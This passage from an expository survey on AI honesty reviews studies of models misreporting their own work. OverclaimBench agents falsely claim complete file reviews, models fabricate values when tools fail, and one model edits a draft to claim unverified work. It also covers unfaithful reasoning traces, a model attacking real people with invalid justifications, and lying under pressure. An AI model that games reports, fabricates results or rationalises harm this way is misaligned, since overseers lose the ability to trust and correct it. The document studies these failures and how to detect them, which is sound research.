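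In a later experiment, the researchers told four newer models to argue for the theories and allowed them to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories anyway, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. In both this study and JANUS, the researchers gave the models their goals, so neither is evidence that a model would mislead people to pursue its own goals.

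### How readers respond to citations

A doctor who opened the three papers in the ten-trial example would find that each one says what the assistant reported. Most readers don't even open the cited papers, although citations seem to make them trust an answer more.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), presented at the AI conference AAAI, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and software added zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer, while others got random links taken from earlier participants' questions. Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, but the difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

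Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their regression suggests that random citations had only a small effect, adding about 0.13 points compared with 0.39 for relevant ones. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The evidence is therefore stronger for relevant citations than for random ones. But even the relevant citations were search results that the software attached after GPT-4 had written the answer, so a citation could raise trust without supporting the answer.

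Participants could see a link's address by moving the mouse over it. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, just under 10%, and they tended to trust those answers less. This is only a correlation. Seeing an irrelevant address might lower trust, or people who already doubt an answer might be more likely to check it. Ding and colleagues favor the second explanation. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

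Records of real searches show even less checking. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports that people clicked a cited source on only 1% of visits to results pages with an AI Overview. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link* gives the same percentages for a study of 900 US adults and nearly 69,000 searches in March 2025. Many of those searches probably didn't need checking, so the low click rate doesn't necessarily mean that readers were careless.

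Chatbot users may check references somewhat more often. A user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that people clicked ChatGPT's references about 12% of the time, the highest rate of any system tested. Users were highly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

People say they check much more than this. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original sources. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* puts the figure at 4% among all respondents in 27 markets, but many of them may not use chatbots for news.

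### Cheaper checking and tests of completeness

Citations make checking easier for readers who open the sources, even if few do. A specialist who sees the answer about the ten trials can start from the three cited papers, look for other trials of the same drug, and publish a correction that helps later readers. This works well for a public report, but if the assistant answers one doctor privately, nobody else is likely to see the answer.

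Citation requirements also rule out some lies. The assistant would fail a support check if it said that all ten trials succeeded, or cited one of the seven null trials as evidence of a benefit. The conspiracy experiment suggests that such restrictions help, but that a model can still persuade people of something false without most of its false claims.

A completeness test checks for omission more directly. If a register lists all ten trials, software can compare the answer with the register and report that seven are missing. However, the test depends on the quality of the list. Medicine has trial registers, but people would disagree about which facts belong on the list for a question such as whether a city should build a tram line.

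Completeness tests also miss distortions created by order and wording. Nearly all the summaries in JANUS would pass such a test, and Giannouris and colleagues warn that checking fact coverage alone may not detect the problem. Another model could judge the overall impression, but it might be misled too. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, found that most of the models they tested accepted claims that true statements suggested but did not establish.

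### An opposing advocate with verified quotes

Another remedy is to have a second model argue the other side. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using models that are now old. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they could not read. In one version, a single model with access to the story argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. In the other, two models with the same access argued for opposite answers. Software marked a quote as verified if it exactly matched the text.

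The judges chose the correct answer at these rates:

| Judges | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Quote checking made false answers harder to defend. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotes and left only the arguments, model judges became less accurate because the side defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. Judges were most accurate when they saw only the quotes, which suggests that the arguments around them helped the wrong side.

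But a single adviser could mislead with real quotes. Khan and colleagues reviewed the human judges' mistakes and found that in 74% of those made with one adviser, the judge had failed to draw out the key evidence. The adviser often quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. Like the doctor in the ten-trial example, judges could not easily tell whether an adviser was hiding contrary evidence or there was none to hide.

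When there are two debaters, one can quote the passage the other left out. When Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive arguments, model judges became more accurate with two debaters but less accurate with one adviser. Human judges still chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates, most often because the debater with the right answer had picked poor quotes.

An opposing model could therefore remedy the ten-trial answer if it can find the seven null trials. Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the full text of the story, which was short enough for a model to read. Two assistants that search the same incomplete index might both miss the null trials and then debate incomplete evidence. Khan and colleagues also say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models, or on questions that require much more evidence, such as those that depend on a whole scientific literature.

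## What models report about their own actions

A second assistant could read the doctor's twelve papers and dispute the first assistant's account of what they show about the drug. But the only way to check whether the first assistant opened the papers is to look at the execution record, the log of its tool calls and their results. Software can use this log to check the claim "I read all twelve papers" almost as mechanically as it checks a quotation.

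### The o3 case

In April 2025 the research organization Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. Smyth and colleagues cite it as evidence that models claim to have taken actions they never took. They also report OpenAI's later explanation that the graders used in o3's training had rewarded attempts that looked successful. If a grader sees only the final message, a model that writes "I ran the tests and they pass" earns the same reward whether or not it ran them, and writing the sentence takes far less work than running the tests.

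OpenAI responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. This is similar to the abstention rewards for factual questions described in "Training models to answer from sources". The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 offers its best coding performance yet* reports that o3 gave confident, made-up answers about images that did not exist 86.7% of the time, while its successor, GPT-5, did so 9% of the time. The article also reports that the deception rate OpenAI measured in representative conversations fell from 4.8% to 2.1%.

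A missing image makes the whole task impossible. More often, agents could finish a long task but don't, and then have to report how much of it they did.

### OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench (September 2026) to test this. It has five file-review tasks:

- auditing the security of a billing service (100 files)
- reviewing the configuration of a company's computing infrastructure (100 files)
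- deciding whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- checking a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- planning a software team's next round of work from its backlog (519 files)

The agent writes a one-page brief and, as the prompt instructs, describes the scope of its review. The prompt does not encourage cheating. Each proprietary model's context window is large enough to hold all the files for any task.

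Twelve models attempted each task 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their companies' command-line products, and the four open-weight models ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.

Software then compared the text that the tools returned with the files. It counted a file as touched if the returned text included at least one line found in no other file. When an agent had left any file untouched, a judge model used the agent's report and the list of touched and untouched files to classify whether the agent had admitted the gap, not mentioned it, or falsely claimed to have read everything. Smyth and colleagues call the last two misleading.

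Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). They falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of these, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152. Counting both false claims and silence as misleading, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, or 55% of all runs.

| Model | All files touched | Gap admitted | Silent | False claim | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
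|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% | 65% |
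| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 82% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished about the same number of reviews, but Opus reported a gap in 25 runs and Sol in only 3. Grok 4.6 made the fewest false claims but left gaps unmentioned most often, so counting only explicit false claims would have made it look the most honest.

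Some of the false claims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. Accurate reports could also mislead by omission, as in the previous section. GPT-5.6 Terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. But compiling a file does not show its contents to the model, and the report did not mention that the agent had not opened 85 of the modules.

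An agent can have good reasons to skip files, and some agents said they had done so. In another run on the proofs, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 line by line, gave a breakdown by folder, and named the largest group it had not read. Any of the models could have avoided a misleading label by giving a similar account.

Smyth and colleagues had the judge label each incomplete review eight more times. All eight labels agreed in 91.1% of cases, and most disagreements were about whether a report was silent or made a false claim. Repeated labeling can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time, but the list of untouched files did not depend on the judge.

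### Delegating the reading

Agents can hand part of a task to subagents, which are separate sessions of a model that report back to the main one. Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half of them and forbidding them in the other half:

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
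| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Smyth and colleagues conclude that delegation improves coverage but not honesty. This holds among incomplete reviews, but delegation still leaves the user better off. The share of all reviews that misled the user fell from 46% to about 31%, because far fewer were incomplete. By my arithmetic, the average incomplete review also left fewer files untouched, about 8% with subagents compared with about 23% without them.

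A main agent may also not know which files its subagents skipped. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, cited by Smyth and colleagues, acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Some of the misleading reports involving subagents may therefore repeat the subagents' errors, which is a different problem from misreporting a record that the main agent already has in its context.

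### What the false reports concealed

Smyth and colleagues planted 15 defects across the five tasks, such as a billing service that stored full card numbers and returned them to callers. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Agents that skipped files missed 42.0% when they didn't mention the gap and 58.2% when they falsely claimed a complete review.

Agents that admitted a gap had the highest miss rate, 76.8%, so an honest report does not mean a better review. But a user who learns that 113 proofs are unread can ask for them to be read, while one who believes the review is complete has no reason to. In one security audit, Claude Fable 5 touched 41 of the 100 files, reported that it had read the full source code, and missed all four defects.

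The 1.8 ratio is a rough guide because the groups contain different mixes of models and tasks. The link between reading the evidence and finding defects is much better supported. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when all the evidence for them had reached the model, and 1.8% when it hadn't.

### How far the result generalizes

Smyth and colleagues warn against applying these rates to agent tasks in general. They chose reviews of large collections with scattered evidence, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the test against Anthropic's models, although Opus 5 still had the lowest misleading rate.

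By contrast, a stricter definition of a touched file would probably have raised the count of false claims. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol reported reading all 240 proofs when it had received only 57% of the lines, and this counted as a complete review. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

I find the GPT-5.6 results the most worrying because OpenAI had already begun rewarding honest admissions of failure when it released the models. Even so, 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. A model that learns to admit that a task is impossible may not learn to admit that it left a possible task unfinished.

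Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for overclaiming. The first is that graders may be unable to tell finished work from a convincing summary, as OpenAI said of o3, so training rewards the summary. The second is that the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. A model that learned to report completion would then have behaved the same as one that learned to complete the work, until it was given a longer task. The experiment does not test either explanation, and under either one a model could overclaim without intending to mislead. The section "What models say about their reasoning and intentions" discusses intent.

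### When a tool returns nothing useful

An agent can also do everything the user asked and still have nothing to report because its tool failed. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what a model says when this happens. They wrote 1,024 requests for facts held in fictional company systems, forced the model to call the right tool, and made every call return something unusable.

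Suppose a user asks for the balance of a bank account, and the tool returns the status "ok" with the value "#Zx!!". An honest model says that the service returned an unreadable value. A false refusal also withholds the balance but gives an invented reason, such as "I am not able to access account balances", when the tool exists to do exactly that. A fabrication states a balance, such as $4,182.30, or presents "#Zx!!" as if it were one. If the model passes on the value with a warning, the response counts as hedged. The measure is

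dishonest rate = (fabrications + false refusals) / trials

The word "dishonest" here describes the response and implies nothing about why the model gave it. The main results cover 688 requests that the tool was designed to answer, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model. The system prompt resembled those that companies use in deployment and told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. The dishonest rate was 14.10%, which corresponds to 96 fabrications and one false refusal. It depended heavily on how the tool failed:

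| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest rate |
|---|---|---|
| A server error | error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 0.0% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| No data | ok | 8.1% |
| Data without the needed field | ok | 14.0% |
| Out-of-date information | ok | 18.6% |
| Unreadable characters | ok | 23.3% |
| A "redacted" placeholder | ok | 45.3% |

The model never misreported a failure that the tool had signaled. Its errors occurred when the status was "ok" and it had to recognize on its own that the value was useless, most often when the tool returned something else in place of the answer. Sethi and colleagues suggest that software could check tool results and flag unsignaled failures before the model reads them.

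The 45.3% dishonest rate probably overstates how often a user would be fooled, because it counts repeating the placeholder as fabrication, just like inventing an answer. A person told that their balance is "[REDACTED]" can see that something is wrong, so an invented balance of $4,182.30 is much more dangerous.

The dishonest rate also varied with the system prompt. It was 10.17% without the instruction to rely on the returned value and 24.67% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a framework for building agents. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine such frameworks and found no instructions in any of them for what to do when a tool fails.

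### Requiring a status line

The most effective remedy was to make the model write one line before its answer, either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". Sethi and colleagues added this instruction to the deployment prompt without removing anything, and the rate of dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Of the 688 responses, 92 improved and one got worse.

Telling the model to verify the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, was less effective. The rate fell to 6.54% when the researchers added this instruction to the prompt and to 4.51% when it replaced the instruction to rely on the tool. They conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. This seems plausible, but some of the improvement may come from the status-line instruction also listing most of the failures in the test, including redacted placeholders and unreadable text.

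The line also helped with the prompts of existing frameworks, though less. The rate fell from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's prompt, from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents' prompt, and from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI's prompt on the half of the subject areas held back for the final test.

Other software can read the line and stop an answer marked FAILED from being treated as data. When the model wrote FAILED, its response was honest more than 99.6% of the time. When it left the line out, it fabricated almost half the time, so a missing line is also a useful warning.

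Every tool call in the test failed, however, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often the instruction would lead a model to reject good data. The main results also come from a single 2025 model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and another Gemini model judged the responses. Three other models also fabricated more under the deployment prompt than under the neutral one.

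### Two other tests of tool reporting

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that models report signaled failures honestly. Six models received a request and a record of a visible tool failure, such as a missing attachment or a crashed program. Human annotators found that 22.8% of responses still claimed a success that the evidence did not support.

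The difference probably comes from the users' requests. Four fifths of the requests put the model under some kind of pressure, and the errors came mostly from two kinds of pressure. For the first three models tested, the error rate was 85.0% when the request forced a choice between answers, and it was also high when the request pushed the model to conceal the failure. It was close to zero when the request was neutral, was urgent, or suggested an expected answer. The two studies therefore agree about ordinary questions. Models usually report a visible failure honestly unless the user pushes them to do otherwise.

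Zhu and colleagues also found that a fixed format reduces unsupported claims more than a general instruction does. Telling models not to claim unsupported results cut the rate of such claims from 22.8% to 9.3%, while requiring four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action) cut it to 0.8%. The instruction alone lowered Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 34.0% to 3.0%. It lowered the rate for NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 3 only from 26.5% to 20.5%, and that rate fell further once the model had to fill in the fields. Annotators judged 98.8% of the responses with fields useful, compared with 74.9% of those without any special instruction, so the models were not just refusing. As with the status line, the test had no working tools, and it can't show whether the format causes false alarms.

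The third study, *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026), tested 13 older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model, the agent reported a tool's result although no tool had run.

Most of this came from a fault in the surrounding software. A model would write a request to use a tool and, in the same piece of text, a final answer containing the result it expected. The software accepted the final answer and ended the run before carrying out the request. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model called no tool. One Qwen model used tools in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with a standard interface for tool calls. A developer could fix much of the problem without retraining the model.

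| Study | What happened to the tool | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sethi and colleagues | It failed with an error status | A made-up value or false reason | 0% |
| Sethi and colleagues | It failed with an "ok" status | The same | 3.5–45.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | It visibly failed, often with pressure from the user | A false claim of success | 22.8% |
| Gurram | It never ran | A reported result | 0–42.5% |

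Gurram's results also show how much an evaluator misses without the execution record. Simple text matching rated 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers correct, while software that checked which tools had run, with which inputs and results, rated only 5.6% correct. Three human annotators judged 100 runs against short task descriptions such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and their majority verdict differed from the software's in 18. In eight of those cases, the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result.

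### Tying claims to logged events

Grounding can extend to an agent's actions, with the log as the source. An agent that reports "the tests pass" would link that claim to a logged event, as it would cite a document for an enrollment figure. A checker would then assess whether the event supports the claim.

Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) built LEDGER, which lets a reviewer trace claims in the final report of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, back to records of its work. LEDGER saves the agent's messages, tool calls and results as it works. A second model groups these records into steps, such as inspecting data or running a test, and links them with labels such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". The reviewer can follow these links from a claim to the files and commands behind it, and open the original records.

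In one of Kim and colleagues' two examples, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a library for analyzing networks, and ran tests that passed. It then noticed that it had not handled missing nodes, changed the code, and ran another test for that case. The final report mentioned one passing run. The linked record showed which behavior each test covered, so a reviewer could see what that run had checked. Both examples are demonstrations, and the paper doesn't measure whether reviewers catch more false claims with LEDGER than with an ordinary log.

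Some claims take more evidence to check than others. Checking "I ran the tests" requires evidence of one event, while checking "I read all twelve papers" requires evidence of twelve, along with a list of what was in the folder. OverclaimBench could detect false claims of complete reviews only because it had such a list. Detecting the missing drug trials in the previous section also requires a list, but a folder's contents are much easier to list than all the evidence on a medical question.

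A checker also has to examine the inputs to the agent's tool calls. Gurram secretly changed one input in an agent's first tool call, for example from London to Manchester. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, with and without the change, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Agents rarely noticed the change and reran the call with the correct input. A checker that confirmed only that a weather tool had run and returned the reported temperature would pass an answer about the wrong city.

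Crude automatic checks can do more harm than good. One of Gurram's checks withheld any answer containing a number that did not appear in a tool result. Only 24% of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with 56% of all answers, partly because it treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures.

### What system cards measure

Developers now use system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models, to report on models' false claims of completed work. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include a score for "false completion claims".

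For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and labeled the replies automatically. OpenAI estimates that Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 did in the same kind of simulation. OpenAI tested many behaviors with a loose threshold for statistical significance and no correction for multiple comparisons, so I would treat the exact figure with some caution.

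OpenAI's results for coding agents are less encouraging. When OpenAI simulated how its own staff use these agents, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI describes the absolute rate as low. OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the milder problems. In one case, the model edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. When challenged, it found that its script had assigned the expected answer instead of computing it.

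A 30% improvement in ChatGPT is compatible with misleading reports in 95% of GPT-5.6 Sol's incomplete OverclaimBench reviews, because most ChatGPT conversations don't involve reviewing hundreds of files. The methods also differ, since OpenAI has a model judge the reasoning trace for misaligned behavior, while OverclaimBench compares the report with the log. OpenAI found that Sol's reasoning sometimes includes a plan to disclose a failed tool, but its answer then presents unverified work as complete, which a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss.

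Little evidence exists about how common false reports are in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues on 20,574 real coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the misalignment episodes found. This percentage does not measure how many sessions contained inaccurate self-reports.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. A confession could alert a reviewer to something they would not have thought to look for. But a report of no shortcuts is also a claim about the model's own actions, so someone still has to check it against the log.

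### What a log can miss

Logs of agents' actions have gaps. Kim and colleagues warn that LEDGER's live event capture may miss some kinds of tool use, so they also keep the full session transcript. Command-line products store subagents' work in different places, and Smyth and colleagues had to collect the records before they could count the files an agent had read. An auditor who overlooked those records would accuse an honest agent of overclaiming. Steps that nobody saved can't be checked, and for 12,673 of the 33,583 runs that Gurram analyzed, only the final answer and the step count survived.

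Some actions have effects that the log doesn't record. If an agent reports that it emailed a colleague, the log may show that the mail tool returned "ok", but whether the message arrived depends on systems the log doesn't cover. The bank-balance test shows that an "ok" can be weak evidence. Promises of future work are even harder to check. GPT-5.6's system card includes tests for agents that say they will keep working after the conversation ends when they have no way to do so. The log can't contain the promised work, though it can show that none is scheduled.

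LEDGER's links are also partly a model's interpretation. The saved records are copies of what happened, but a model decides which records belong together and which ones support a claim. Kim and colleagues say that these choices can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records visible.

The agent can also influence the record. The script that assigned the expected answer would have left an accurate log entry showing that it ran and produced the right value. A reviewer would have to read the code to see that it had verified nothing. Smyth and colleagues also cite METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found that some agents have falsified tool calls in their own transcripts. A log is therefore better evidence when separate software writes it and the agent can't change it.

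Even a complete and accurate log shows only what text reached the model. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step, the model approved the proof in some runs. In its reports from those runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change, and said that it had checked the argument line by line, which the log could neither confirm nor refute.

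## What models say about their reasoning and intentions

The doctor's assistant said it preferred one trial "because it was larger" and that it had no stake in the outcome. Neither the papers nor the log shows why the model chose that trial or what it intended.

A log can sometimes contradict a stated reason but can rarely confirm one. If the assistant recommended the trial before opening the other eleven papers, it probably hadn't compared their enrolment figures. If it opened all twelve papers first, the log would look the same whatever the reason for its choice. To test the stated reason, researchers have to change the input, for example by swapping the enrolment figures.

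### Hints that change the answer

In 2025, a team at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen planted hints in multiple-choice questions to test whether models mention them in their reasoning traces. The model answers a question first without a hint, then with one that points to a particular option. If it switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should include the hint.

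*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length did not show that it was complete.

The Anthropic team also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, which made the traces somewhat more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their use of the hints appeared in their traces less than 2% of the time. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that rewarding correct answers also rewards the traces that lead to them, even when those traces are not valid derivations. Rewarding only the answer leaves citations unfaithful for a similar reason.

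Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters predicted almost nothing. The type of hint mattered a lot, and so did the method of scoring:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and a panel of judges |
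|---|---|---|
| "You previously chose this answer" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favors the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects the answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took the answer from a database without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second method accepts any trace that contains telltale words such as "professor said" and sends only the remaining traces to the judges. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace relied on the hint. The large gap for the professor hint suggests that many traces mention the professor's view without giving it as the reason for the answer. The assistant could similarly mention an upbeat abstract in its trace and then give the trial's size as its reason.

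DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in the Anthropic test. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge defined acknowledgment more broadly, and the model may have changed, so these percentages are not a stable property of a model. Some switches may also be coincidences. Switches followed the weakest hint, which only reordered the options, in 186 of 5,976 runs and the "you previously chose this" hint in 650. If chance explains most of the 186, it could also explain a noticeable part of the 650, and in those runs the hint had no effect for the trace to acknowledge.

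A rough keyword count found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but the prompt asked the model to select one option, so a short answer that doesn't mention the hint could be a normal reply. Either way, a user who sees only the answer gets much less information than one who sees the trace.

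### Reasons that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests models' explanations of their ordinary behavior, where researchers have no planted hint to serve as a known cause. It uses counterfactual experiments, which change part of the situation and check whether the model's choice changes as its explanation implies. These experiments found many unfaithful traces, including one that attributed the choice of a cartoon to the show's fame. Other traces gave no false reason but left out so much that a reader could not have predicted what the model did. The paper also cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which models sometimes answered "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with reasoning for each answer.

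A reasoning trace can also continue after the model has settled on its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes research that calls such text "performative". It also cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to get the answer. A trace for a long calculation is therefore better evidence of how the model reached its answer than a trace for a judgment it could make without written steps, such as a preference for one trial over another.

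Reasoning can also lead a model away from its sources. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), models had to stay faithful to supplied documents that they might resist. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's traces, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it in its answer. GPT-4o's most common failure was to discuss the document's structure without mentioning that its answer departed from the document. The paper treats Claude's pattern as more dangerous because the reasoning looks responsible. But a reviewer who also has the original instruction could learn more from Claude's traces, because they show that the model rejected the source.

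A model's stated justification for its actions can be unreliable. During a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

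Such results limit what a developer can learn by reading traces, and monitoring may be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated.

### When an answer contradicts a belief

It is hard to verify a model's reasons for a statement, but easier to test whether the model would otherwise treat the statement as false, which is one part of deception. The MASK benchmark tests this by measuring honesty separately from accuracy. Suppose a model gives the 2020 US poverty rate as 11% when asked neutrally. If it then writes 4% in a campaign leaflet, it has contradicted its own belief. If it believes the rate was 4% and gives that figure in both places, it is inaccurate but honest.

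Ren and colleagues wrote 1,500 situations, each with a prompt that gives the model an incentive to lie. They also asked the model about the same fact three times without pressure, and added two indirect questions if the answer was yes or no. A judge model extracted the position taken in each reply, and software compared the positions. The results matched manual labels 86.4% of the time.

Published lie rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. No model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, because models often evaded the question or had no consistent belief. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

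Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to know more but lie more often under pressure. Training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. If better knowledge does not make a model more honest, there is no obvious reason why better search would.

The negative correlation may be partly an artifact, though. MASK counts a case as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief to contradict, and smaller models have fewer consistent beliefs, so they have fewer opportunities to lie. The positive correlation with accuracy doesn't explain away the lies, but it is safer to conclude that scale failed to improve honesty than that it made models less honest.

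MASK also can't show that a model has deceptive aims of its own. The prompt supplies the incentive to lie, and Ren and colleagues build the intent to mislead into the scenario without checking for it separately. A high lie rate means a model will readily say false things on someone else's behalf. The benchmark doesn't test for omission, so an assistant that hid seven failed trials could get a perfect score.

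A model can also argue itself out of a belief before contradicting it. *Trilemma* (2026) studied agents facing a conflict between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task. In the main experiment, 20 agents acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was false but sent it anyway. Eighteen of them argued away their doubt before sending it, and 12 of those ended up treating the claim as true. Whether such an agent lied depends on whether lying is defined by its initial belief or its belief when it sent the message.

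### Reading and reporting internal states

Young cites work by Kadavath and colleagues which found that models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. This self-knowledge is useful, but it doesn't show that models can tell researchers what they represent internally. A model could predict its success from how familiar the question looks, without being able to report what influenced a particular answer.

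Ren and colleagues told GPT-4o to drop the role that had created the pressure, then asked whether its previous response had been a lie. Its answers agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of cases. This agreement supports the labels, but it's weak evidence that the model has insight into its internal states, because the earlier response was still in the conversation. The model could reread it and compare it with what it knew, much as an outside reader would.

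Researchers can also examine a model's activations instead of relying on its own account. A linear probe is a simple formula that uses these activations to predict something, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe classifies a statement as false while the model asserts it, the model is less likely to be asserting it out of ignorance.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small model to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules, using a reward that favored claiming that it did. In runs where the model learned to make this claim almost regardless of the truth, a probe fitted before training could still read the correct answer from the model's activations.

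Probes work less well on lies that differ from their training examples. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B. Those trained on one of five kinds of truth also worked on the other four, but they did poorly on sycophantic lies and when the prompt told the model to be dishonest, making a false statement the expected one. A developer who doesn't know what form a lie would take can't be sure a probe would detect it.

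Even a perfect truth probe would not show a model's aim in saying something false. Shi and colleagues point out that a model can represent the correct answer and still say something false because of a trained habit. Strategic deception should also involve representations of what the recipient believes and of how misleading them would help, and a truth probe does not measure either. In *Would this change your answer?*, interpretability tools did not improve explanations of the behavior of Qwen3-8B, a small model.

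### Consistency when a model suspects a test

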